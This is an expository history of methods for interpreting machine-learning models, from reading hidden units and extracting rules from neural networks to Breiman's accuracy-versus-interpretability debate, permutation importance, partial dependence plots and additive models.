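By the time of the Montreal workshop in 1995, researchers had spent about a decade trying to work out what trained neural networks had learned. Most of a network's weights have no meaning on their own, whereas each question in a decision tree concerns some fact about the case, even if a long tree is tedious to follow. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) compared a trained network to Fermat's comment on his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery without revealing it.

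Some researchers examined the hidden units to see what they responded to. Others translated the network into rules or a decision tree, or scored each input by importance.

### Reading the hidden units

According to Bau, the researchers who developed back-propagation were looking for a plausible computational model of the brain and wanted to know whether such a model could find reasonable solutions from examples alone. Counting its errors would not answer that question, so they had a scientific reason to look inside their networks. Rumelhart and colleagues did not think brains learn by back-propagation in its existing form, but they thought the representations it built were interesting enough to justify looking for more realistic learning procedures.

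The symmetry detector gave the firmest result. Its two hidden units had the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetric pattern, whose weighted inputs did not cancel, switched on exactly one of them, and that unit turned the output off. Anyone with the published weights can check all 64 input patterns by hand.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on a task with more to discover. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians, and turned them into 104 facts such as "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer." Given a person and a relationship, the network had to switch on the output unit for every correct relative. Each person had a separate input unit, which did not indicate their nationality, age or side of the family. These 24 units fed only six hidden units, so the network had to represent each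 person with six numbers.

After training on 100 of the facts, Hinton drew the weights from the 24 people to the six units as black and white rectangles and looked for patterns. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Nationality had little effect on most of the other units, so each English person had nearly the same description as the Italian in the same position. Unit 2 represented the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one. Unit 6 represented the branch of the family.

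Properties such as nationality and generation help identify a person's relatives. Colin is English and belongs to the youngest generation, so his aunt must be English and one generation older. Hinton called these small steps micro-inferences. The network can use the same step for many facts, so it doesn't have to store each fact separately.

He was initially surprised that none of the six units recorded a person's sex. He thought this was probably because all 12 relationship words already determine the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is a woman whether she is Colin's aunt or his sister Charlotte's. One of the six hidden units for relationships recorded only the sex of the answer. He argued that recording the first person's sex would have been more useful if the list had included "spouse". The hidden units reflected what these particular questions required, which did not include everything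 a person would consider basic about a family.

Hinton suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, rather than claiming that its activity means "old". This avoids awkward questions about whether the network understands what "old" means.

Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. After every adjustment, the program reduced each weight by 0.2 per cent, so a weight stayed large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. This has the same effect as the penalty on squared coefficients in ridge regression. Hinton ran 1,500 passes through the facts with this penalty, whereas without it the network reached negligible error after 573. The penalty also sometimes split one job between two units, which made the network harder to read. This happened because two weights of 2 have a smaller sum of squares (8) than a single weight of 4 (16).

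The evidence for Hinton's interpretation was suggestive but limited. He trained the network twice from different starting weights and tested it on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right the first time and three the second. Direct correlations between people could not explain this, because during training the person in each test fact had appeared only with other answers. The network must have learned some of the families' structure. But there were only eight test answers, and they do not show that unit 1, for example, played the role Hinton attributed to it. He could have tested that by switching the unit off and checking whether the network began to confuse English and Italian relatives.

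Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg studied a larger network, NETtalk, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had to learn, for instance, that c sounds different in "cat" and "city". The network had 80 hidden units, and many of them were active for any given letter, so labelling the units one at a time was not very promising.

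Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared patterns of activity across the whole hidden layer. They took 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as c with the sound of k, and averaged each hidden unit's activity over all occurrences of each pairing. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering program joined the most similar lists, then kept joining the resulting groups until they formed a single hierarchy. Vowels and consonants formed completely separate branches. Vowel pairings with the same letter tended to be close together, while consonant pairings were grouped more by how similar they sounded.

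They repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the hierarchies were almost the same. Kaiser had similarly judged rotations in factor analysis by whether the same factors reappeared when the tests changed. Because NETtalk's clusters reappeared across networks, they are a firmer finding than a label for one unit in one network, though a less specific one. The hierarchy shows which pairings produce similar activity but not how the network gets from that activity to a sound, and some similarity was to be expected because similar sounds require similar outputs.

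Researchers still look inside networks for concepts that nobody labelled. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a commercial language model. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers instead studied "features" that a second network had learned from the activity of many units. They also suppressed or replaced features to check whether the output changed as they predicted. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

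### Turning weights into rules

Finding patterns in hidden units depended on the researcher's judgment, whereas rule extraction was meant to be a procedure a computer could carry out from start to finish.

The method simplified the network by treating every unit as either fully on or fully off. Each unit then acts as a yes-or-no rule that is met when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and the task is to find which combinations of inputs turn it on. For example, a unit with a threshold of 3.5 might have three inputs, A, B and C, with weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. No single input is enough to turn it on, but any two are, because the pairs of weights add up to 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9.

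The existing methods searched for every such combination. For this unit they would produce three rules: "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". All three are correct, but a reader has to compare them to notice that the inputs are interchangeable. The lists also grow quickly. A unit with ten equal inputs that needs any five of them takes 252 rules to describe. A unit with 30 inputs has about a billion combinations to search, so programs had to limit the search. Towell and Shavlik describe an attempt by Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

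Towell and Shavlik wanted to extract the single rule "at least two of A, B and C". Their M-of-N method has six steps. To illustrate the third, suppose the unit also has two weak inputs, D and E, with weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

1. Group inputs with similar weights. A, B and C form one group, and D and E another.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average. A, B and C now have a weight of 2.0, and D and E have 0.15.
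3. Remove groups that make no difference. D and E add at most 0.3. With one of A, B and C on, the total is then no more than 2.3, which is too low, and two of them reach 4.0 without any help.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units become active. The threshold here can stay at 3.5.
5. Write out what remains as a rule: the unit is on if 2.0 × (the number of A, B and C that are on) is greater than 3.5.
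6. Simplify the arithmetic where possible. Since 3.5 / 2.0 = 1.75, the unit needs at least two of the three.

The format includes ordinary rules as special cases. Requiring all three of A, B and C is the same as joining them with "and", and requiring at least one is the same as joining them with "or".

Towell and Shavlik began with rules from textbooks or the scientific literature and built a network with a unit for each term in the rules, instead of starting with random weights. They then trained the network on examples and extracted a corrected set of rules. The hidden units therefore had names from the start, much as an expert had named the concepts in Shapiro's chess trees. The extracted rules could use these names as long as training had not changed what the units stood for. Their inspections suggested that the meanings were usually stable, but they acknowledged that large shifts could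 make the rules hard to understand.

One of their tests was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The biologists' original rules required exact matches and recognised none of the promoters. After training, the network had about 3,000 links, from which M-of-N extracted nine rules. The older kind of search produced 322 rules on average, with 1,582 conditions.

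One of the nine rules is satisfied if at least three of five particular letters are in the right places. Others are more difficult. One adds 5.1 points for each match with one list of letters and 3.1 for each match with another, subtracts points for matches with two further lists, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky" but thought them vastly easier to understand than the network. They also found, possibly of interest to biologists, that the extracted rules had dropped all the original conditions about the twist of the DNA. A different program, which edited the original rules without using a network, had dropped those conditions too.

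On new sequences, the extracted promoter rules were about as accurate as the network and more accurate than the rules from any other method they tried. They reproduced its output on 99 per cent of the training examples. In a second test, on the places where cells cut out superfluous DNA, they matched the network 93 per cent of the time. But the agreement was much worse when the network made a mistake:

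| Task | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 98% | 10% |
| Places where cells cut out DNA | 95% | 31% |

The network made few mistakes on the promoters it had trained on, so the 10 per cent is based on few cases. Still, there is good reason to expect low agreement, because M-of-N discards small weights, many of which reflect chance patterns in the training data. In artificial problems with a known answer, the extracted rules usually became completely correct after fewer examples than the network needed. Towell and Shavlik compared extraction to pruning.

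When the method removes weights, the resulting rules can be more accurate than the network because they are less faithful to it. That helps a biologist who wants good rules about DNA. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know when the network will fail, because the removed weights may be the ones that cause the failures.

### Learning a tree from the network's answers

The M-of-N method needed access to the weights and a network built in a special way. In a doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) instead treated extraction as a separate learning problem. Craven's program tried to predict the network's answers rather than outcomes in the world, so it could make up any case and run the network to get the answer.

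Craven and Shavlik described the program, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree much as CART does, but invents extra cases for the lower branches, where CART can run short of data. In the tree for the cardiac-arrest patients, only ten people had a fast rhythm and failed to improve after defibrillation, which is too few to choose another question reliably. If a network had learned the same task, TREPAN could invent a thousand such patients and record the network's prediction for each.

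TREPAN first replaces the true outcomes of the training cases with the network's predictions. It then expands the branch where another question could improve the match most, using the score

score = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the proportion of cases that reach it by the proportion of those on which the tree and the network disagree, and it expands the highest-scoring branch first. A branch that 40 per cent of cases reach, with 90 per cent fidelity, scores 0.04. One that only 10 per cent reach, with 50 per cent fidelity, scores 0.05 and is expanded first. To expand a branch, the program generates cases that fit the earlier answers on it and adds them to any training cases there until it has at least 1,000. It finds the best question about a single input and then tries to extend it to the form "at least m of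 these n conditions". A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives the same prediction for every case in it. Craven and Shavlik also limited every tree to 15 questions.

They compared TREPAN with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, which built decision trees directly from the data. The table shows accuracy and fidelity on cases that were not used to train any of the programs.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
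|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party of a member of Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Learning from an imperfect network worked better than learning from the true outcomes because the network had already generalised from the data better than C4.5 could, and because TREPAN had many more cases from which to choose the questions lower in its trees.

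The comparison of tree sizes is less convincing. TREPAN's trees were limited to 15 questions, but each question could contain several conditions. For promoters, TREPAN's trees had about 24 conditions and C4.5's had 11, while for protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's had 36 and C4.5's had 155. Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as C4.5's, but they based this on size alone and did not test the trees on readers.

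The fidelity figures are high partly because they include the easy cases that both the network and the tree get right. Since each task has two possible outcomes, the table contains enough information to calculate how often a tree repeats the network's mistakes. For heart disease, the network was wrong in 15.5 per cent of cases, and the tree made the same mistake in 13.9 per cent of cases, or about 90 per cent of the network's errors. The proportion was 83 per cent for the members of Congress, 58 per cent for protein-coding DNA and 40 per cent for promoters. Unlike the heart-disease tree, the promoter tree would not be a useful guide to where its network goes wrong.

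TREPAN could invent impossible cases, because it drew each input's value separately, according to how common that value was in the training data, and ignored how the inputs were related. If the data included sex and pregnancy, for example, it could invent a pregnant man. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real cases, so this did not inflate their figures. But TREPAN could still have added some questions to a tree because of how the network classified impossible cases.

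### Judging extraction methods

So many extraction methods had appeared by 1995 that Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a classification, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Their best-known distinction is between decompositional methods, such as M-of-N, which extract rules from individual units and combine them, and pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, which use only the network's inputs and outputs. They called mixtures of the two eclectic. They also compared methods by the form of the rules, the computing time, and whether the network needed special training.

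M-of-N's promoter rules include intermediate concepts, such as a particular binding site, because the network had units for them, whereas a TREPAN tree contains only inputs and predictions. TREPAN therefore cannot distinguish two networks that give identical outputs through completely different calculations. Hoffman's regression models of clinicians had the same limitation, which is why he called them paramorphic. However, TREPAN works on a network of any design, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could also describe models other than neural networks.

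Andrews and his colleagues proposed four criteria for the quality of the rules themselves. Accuracy is how well the rules classify new cases, and fidelity is how well they reproduce the network's behavior. Consistency means that retraining the network produces rules that classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and conditions.

No method could guarantee all four. Towell and Shavlik noted that rules are certain to match the network only if they copy each unit and its links exactly, and such a copy is no easier to understand than the original. A closer match generally required many more rules. TREPAN made this trade-off explicit by letting users limit the size of the tree, but they still had to decide how much fidelity to give up. NETtalk's three networks had also shown that very different weights can produce similar behaviour. Rules that depended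 on the details of one set of weights might therefore not hold after retraining, even if the network's accuracy stayed the same.

Rule extraction also depended on having inputs that people could interpret. A biologist who knows what the letters stand for can learn something from the rule "at least three of these five letters." A rule about the brightness of several hundred points in a photograph could describe a network's behavior exactly and still not help a reader understand it.

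### Scoring the inputs from the weights

Scientists who used neural networks in place of regression often just wanted to know which inputs mattered, as statisticians did, but a network has no single coefficient for each input. In a 1991 article in the magazine *AI Expert*, David Garson proposed a way to calculate a score for each input from the network's weights. His method became especially popular in ecology.

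Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, set out the calculation for a network with one hidden layer. For each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, multiply the two weights and ignore the sign. Within each hidden unit, divide every input's product by the total for that unit, so that the inputs' shares add up to 1. Then average each input's shares over the hidden units. As a formula,

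importance of input i = (1/H) Σₕ ( |wᵢₕvₕ| / Σₖ |wₖₕvₕ| )

where H is the number of hidden units, wᵢₕ is the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and vₕ is the weight from that hidden unit to the output. The inner sum runs over all the inputs.

Ignoring the signs can give a badly wrong answer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, A and B, both of which have an output weight of 1:

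| Input | Weight to A | Weight to B | Garson's importance | Sum of signed products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 | 67% | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 33% | 2 |

In each hidden unit, the first input has a share of 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds, so Garson's method gives it 67 per cent of the importance. Now suppose the hidden units simply pass on their totals without applying a curve. The output is

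(2x₁ + x₂) + (−2x₁ + x₂) = 2x₂

The first input's effects cancel out, so it does not change the prediction. Kingston and colleagues warned about this kind of case, in which an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another.

In the form they give, the formula also has the output weight vₕ in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the output therefore counts as much as one that dominates it.

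The obvious fix is to keep the signs and add up the products for each input. In the example, this gives 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0 for the first input and 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for the second, which is correct. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, called this the connection weight approach and tested it against the other methods ecologists commonly used. They generated artificial data with relationships they had set themselves, whereas an earlier comparison had used real data, for which nobody knew the true importance of the inputs.

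The connection weight approach had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking of the inputs, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly; the others identified just the first few or none. Garson's method, the most popular in the ecological literature, did worst.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most such comparisons had methodological flaws, and ran a new simulation. Garson's method was preferable to connection weights in every sample, so this study and the earlier one cannot both support a general recommendation.

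The example with two inputs suggests one way that such results can come about. If the weights stay the same but each hidden unit passes its total through the usual S-shaped curve, the first input can strongly affect the output even though its signed products still add up to 0. When the second input is 2 and the first is 0, both hidden units have a total of 2, which the curve turns into 0.88, and the output unit receives 1.76. When the first input is 2 instead, the totals are 6 and −2, the curve gives 0.998 and 0.12, and the output unit receives about 1.12. Setting the first input to −2 has the same effect, so moving it away from zero in either direction lowers the output. Garson's method overrates inputs whose effects cancel, while the connection weight approach can miss inputs that raise the output over part of their range and lower it over another. Either method may therefore do better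 in a simulation, depending on which kind of relationship the simulation contains.

Kingston and colleagues tried to find out whether an input's score was larger than chance would produce. They adapted a procedure that Olden had developed with Donald Jackson in 2002. The analyst shuffles the outcomes to break their connection with the inputs, trains a new network, and records each input's score. After repeating this many times, the analyst keeps only the inputs whose original scores are higher than 95 per cent of their scores from shuffled data, then starts again with those inputs.

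The researchers tested this pruning procedure on an artificial series of numbers, similar to records of river flow, in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier plus random noise. The initial network had the previous 15 values as inputs and five hidden units. After several rounds of removal, only the three correct inputs and no hidden units remained. This was the right structure because the true relationship was a weighted sum. With back-propagation, the remaining weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57, compared with true values of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5.

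An intermediate network from the same study is harder to interpret. It still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units, and its highest scores by far were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which had no role in the series. Yet its error on the noisy data was 0.542, marginally lower than the correct network's 0.544. Kingston and colleagues concluded that it had learned the wrong relationship and that the usual measure of error had not revealed this. But they also found that the two networks' outputs almost coincided on a graph. If so, the two irrelevant inputs cannot have changed the output much, and their high scores may reflect the scoring method more than the network. For instance, a hidden unit whose total is always on a flat part of its curve can have large weights and almost no effect.

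Some researchers stopped using the weights. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomised the inputs one after another and measured how much each contributed to the network's ability to predict, much as Breiman had done for random forests by shuffling an input's values. This method would avoid overrating an input because of a large weight into a hidden unit stuck on the flat part of its curve, since randomising that input would leave the predictions almost unchanged.

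## Did a more accurate model have to be harder to understand?

Leo Breiman devised the shuffling test for a kind of model that he thought nobody could read. He had helped create CART, and had worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to understand, and that statisticians should use them anyway and find other ways to learn from them.

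### Two cultures

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the "data modeling" culture assume that a particular kind of process generated the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise. They estimate the model's parameters and use them to draw conclusions about the world. Those in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. He guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture.

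Breiman's main objection to data models was that their conclusions are about the model, and apply to nature only if the model resembles it. He described a study of whether a university paid women less than men, in which researchers fitted a linear regression with 25 input variables and found a statistically significant coefficient for gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had established that a linear equation suited the data. The usual tests would not have helped much. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and made the true relationship increasingly curved, they did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He thought it was better to check how well a model predicts cases not used to fit it.

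Two models with about the same error may still relate the inputs to the outcome in different ways. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from 30. Many of the resulting regressions typically have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest, and two of these might have no inputs in common. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

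The effect weakens the case for simple models. A reader can understand a five-input equation and still have no reason to prefer its account to that of another equation that fits equally well with five different inputs. Breiman suggested combining many competing models into one, which is often more accurate and changes less when the data change. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that the same problem may recur, since many different combinations may also fit equally well. It proposes studying a variable's importance across a whole class of models.

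### From one tree to a forest

Breiman preferred to combine models using a random forest. The program draws a random sample of the cases, with some repeated and others left out, and grows a decision tree on it. At each split, it considers only a few randomly chosen inputs, so the trees differ. After growing perhaps 100 trees, it classifies a new case by the trees' majority vote.

| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
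|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because the votes of 100 trees are very hard to follow. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma. The table supports him on the letter and digit datasets, but on the diabetes dataset the forest is only about one percentage point more accurate than a single tree.

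People who can read a tree may still draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the late 1970s, Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One split separated District N, where delays were longer. On his way out, Breiman heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But the tree did not show what caused the delays.

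Breiman thought it was wrong to frame the problem as a choice between accuracy and interpretability. People want a readable model so that they can learn how the inputs are related to the outcome, and he argued that they could learn this from a forest without reading it.

### The hepatitis patients

His tool for this was permutation importance, which measures how much a model's errors increase when the values of one input are shuffled. For example, the simplest model for the 168 cardiac-arrest patients predicts revival if the initial rhythm was fibrillation or tachycardia, and it makes 15 errors. Shuffling the rhythms among the patients gives 35 random people one of these fast rhythms. On average, the model then wrongly predicts revival for 30 of them and misses 19 of the people whom the paramedics revived. Its errors rise from 15 to 49, so the importance of rhythm to this model is 227 per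 cent. Shuffling an input that the model does not use leaves the errors unchanged, so its importance is zero. In a forest, the program shuffles each input among the cases that a tree's sample left out, so it measures the loss of accuracy on cases that are new to the tree.

Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. There were 19 inputs, which he referred to by number. An earlier analysis by Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had selected inputs 6, 12, 14 and 19. In Breiman's logistic regression, inputs 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their margins of error. The forest's permutation scores picked out 12 and 17. He then tested these choices by fitting models with only the selected inputs:

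| Model | Inputs | Error on held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

Predictions from inputs 7 and 11 were less accurate than predicting survival for everyone, so the regression's coefficients had been a poor guide to which inputs mattered. Inputs 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and a forest with both was no more accurate than a forest with either one alone. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data.

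Breiman's results are less favourable to complex models than he suggested. A logistic regression with input 12 alone was more accurate than one with all 19, so part of the forest's advantage came from the regression having too many inputs for 155 patients. The forest was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the one-input regression, a difference of about five patients. The forest helped Breiman find input 12, but Gregory had already included it among his four.

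### Cox, Efron and Hoadley reply

The journal printed Breiman's article with responses from other statisticians. David Cox, who had invented the standard model for survival times, disagreed most strongly. He accepted that a black box could be the better choice for some predictions under familiar conditions, such as short-term flood forecasts. But he pointed out that people often want to predict what will happen when conditions change. His examples included the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10 per cent. A model that has only learned patterns in existing data may not help with such predictions, which Cox thought became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also thought Breiman had caricatured statisticians, since careful ones don't apply a standard model mechanically.

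Breiman agreed with Cox about predictions under new conditions when data are scarce. He answered Cox's charge of caricature by saying that far more people analyse data using packaged software than analyse it as carefully as Cox does.

Bradley Efron doubted the comparisons of accuracy. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the exciting new method than the dull old one. He also thought that prediction was rarely enough. A post office only needs to read the address on an envelope, but Gregory had studied hepatitis partly to understand the disease.

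Efron objected that when he and Persi Diaconis repeated Gregory's kind of analysis on 500 random resamples of the hepatitis patients, none of Gregory's four inputs was selected in more than 60 per cent of them. Breiman attributed this to inputs 12 and 17 substituting for each other. Efron replied that one or the other had appeared in 60 per cent of the resamples, but input 19 had appeared in 59 per cent on its own. He asked in what sense any of the three was important. Breiman conceded that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

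Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, agreed with much of the article but thought the Occam dilemma was avoidable. His company's clients insisted on models they could interpret, and he said the company could supply very accurate ones. He also questioned whether anyone could measure an input's importance, because he expected that someone could build an equally accurate model without that input, and the input would then have no importance.

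Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass still sided with Cox and Efron. In *The Two Cultures*, he called Breiman's observations important and timely but objected to putting prediction ahead of explanation.

### What shuffling and averaging can miss

Hoadley's point applies even to models that make identical predictions. Suppose a data set records each person's height in both centimetres and inches, and the outcome depends only on height. One model uses the centimetres, another uses the inches, and a third averages the two after converting them to the same scale. All three predict perfectly. If the outcome has a variance of 1, shuffling the centimetres raises the average squared error from 0 to 2 in the centimetre model and to 0.5 in the averaging model, but leaves it at 0 in the inch model. Permutation importance therefore measures how much a particular model relies on an input,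 and different models can rely on different inputs to make the same predictions.

Shuffling also creates records of people who are both 190 centimetres and 60 inches tall. *Interpretable machine learning* points out that a model was never trained on such combinations and is unlikely to be given them in use, so its errors on them can be misleading. An analyst can shuffle values only among similar cases, but the importance score then measures something different. Among people of the same height in inches, shuffling the centimetres changes nothing, so the input's importance falls to zero in all three models.

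Permutation importance also gives no indication of whether raising an input raises or lowers the prediction. Jerome Friedman, another of CART's creators, introduced a graph for this purpose in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). To make a partial dependence plot for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 40, leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for 41, 42 and so on, and plots the averages. As a formula,

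PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ)

where f is the model, v is the chosen value of the input, zᵢ stands for the other inputs of case i, and n is the number of cases.

The plot works well if the input's effect simply adds to the effects of the others. If f = g(x₁) + h(x₂), the average is g(v) plus a constant, so the plot has exactly the shape of g. But suppose that the model is

f = x₁ × x₂

and that x₂ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. Then

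PD(v) = ½ (v × 1) + ½ (v × −1) = 0

for every v, and the plot for x₁ is a flat line. If x₁ were the dose of a drug and x₂ a patient's genetic type, each extra unit would raise the prediction by one in half the patients and lower it by one in the rest. A physician who saw only the plot would think that the dose did not matter.

Permutation importance would detect this, because giving patients each other's doses changes their predictions. Analysts can also draw a separate line for each patient instead of an average, a later method called individual conditional expectation. Half of the lines would slope up and half down. But both kinds of plot can include impossible cases, such as pregnant 80-year-olds when every patient's age is set to 80.

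### How much accuracy did simple models give up?

In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), Robert Holte had already tested rules that use only one input. His program, 1R, tries each input, predicts the most common outcome for each value or range of values, and keeps the input that gives the fewest errors. For the cardiac-arrest patients, it would choose heart rhythm and make 15 errors, compared with nine for the tree with four groups. Holte tried 1R on 16 data sets that machine-learning researchers often used. On most of them, its rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than trees built by a version of Quinlan's program.

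The data sets may have been unusually easy, since a rule that uses a single input can do well only if that input carries most of the useful information. No such rule could come close to a forest at telling the 26 letters apart. Still, Holte's results showed that researchers could not assume a complicated model was worth having without trying a simple one first.

David Hand made a broader argument in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He compared the improvement from a simple model with the largest improvement anyone had achieved:

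share = (error of guessing − error of the simple model) / (error of guessing − error of the best model)

On a range of standard data sets, a simple linear method achieved most of the possible improvement over always predicting the most common outcome. Hand thought the remaining gain was often too small to matter in practice. Comparisons normally assume that future cases will resemble past ones, that the recorded outcomes are correct, and that the measure of error reflects what users care about. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the resulting loss can easily exceed the complex model's advantage.

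Applying Hand's formula to Breiman's figures gives mixed results. For the hepatitis patients, the logistic regression with all 19 inputs achieved 39 per cent of the forest's improvement, and the one with input 12 achieved 59 per cent. For letters, guessing is wrong about 96 per cent of the time, so a single tree achieved 90 per cent of the forest's improvement. Yet the tree made more than three times as many errors as the forest, which would matter a great deal to someone using it to read addresses.

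### Additive models

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani had proposed a compromise in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986). Their models keep the sum from linear regression but replace each weight with a curve:

transformed prediction = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a yes-or-no outcome, the transformed prediction is usually the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression. The data determine the shape of each curve. For an ordinary numerical outcome, the program starts with flat curves, then fits a smooth curve for the first input to what the other inputs leave unexplained. It does the same for each input in turn and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing.

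A physician can look at the curve for age and see, for example, that risk is steady until 60 and then climbs. The model uses this curve exactly as drawn in every prediction, whereas a partial dependence plot of a forest shows only an average. But an ordinary additive model cannot represent an effect that depends on another input. Suppose again that the outcome is x₁ × x₂ and that x₂ is equally often +1 and −1, regardless of x₁. The curve for x₁ is then flat. If x₁ averages zero, the curve for x₂ is flat too, and the model makes the same prediction for every case. Later versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, and a reader can inspect each term as a coloured grid.

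Hoadley's credit scorecards were additive models with steps instead of smooth curves. Fair, Isaac had been building them since the 1960s, before the method had its present name. For one data set, Hoadley built a "Fat Scorecard" with 27 borrower characteristics and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. It also outperformed a thinner, more conventional scorecard on borrowers from one, two and three years later, so in this case the added complexity did not hurt performance as conditions changed.

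Hoadley called his models very interpretable, but the company's more sophisticated products had 10 to 20 separate scorecards and up to 100 characteristics. A lawyer or regulator could check each weight without understanding how the whole model behaved. Hoadley's evidence was that clients and regulators accepted the models, not a test of what they understood.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues in Pittsburgh compared simple and complex models in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). They wanted to help doctors identify patients who could safely be treated at home. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, and clinical experts chose 46 inputs. The researchers used eight methods to build models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11 per cent had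 died.

Each model ranked the patients by their chance of survival or directly selected those it expected to live. The researchers then measured how many of the predicted survivors had died. When the models picked out the safest 30 per cent or so, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those patients had died, whichever model made the choice. For selections of between 10 and 60 per cent of patients, every model's error rate was within one percentage point of every other's. The models differed far more in size:

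| Method | Inputs | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on inputs chosen by a causal-discovery program | 9 | 10 |
| Simple Bayesian classifier | 20 | 136 |
| If-then rules (average of six sets) | 41 | 475 |
| Neural network | 46 | About 600 |

A difference of one point could still matter when the error rate was only 1.5 per cent. American hospitals admitted more than 900,000 pneumonia patients in 1987. If doctors had sent 30 per cent of them home, each tenth of a percentage point in the error rate would have meant about 270 people who were predicted to survive but died. The test set was far too small to detect such differences. Gregory Cooper and colleagues estimated that distinguishing logistic regression from the other methods would take between 27,419 and 2.6 million cases. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper still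 argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

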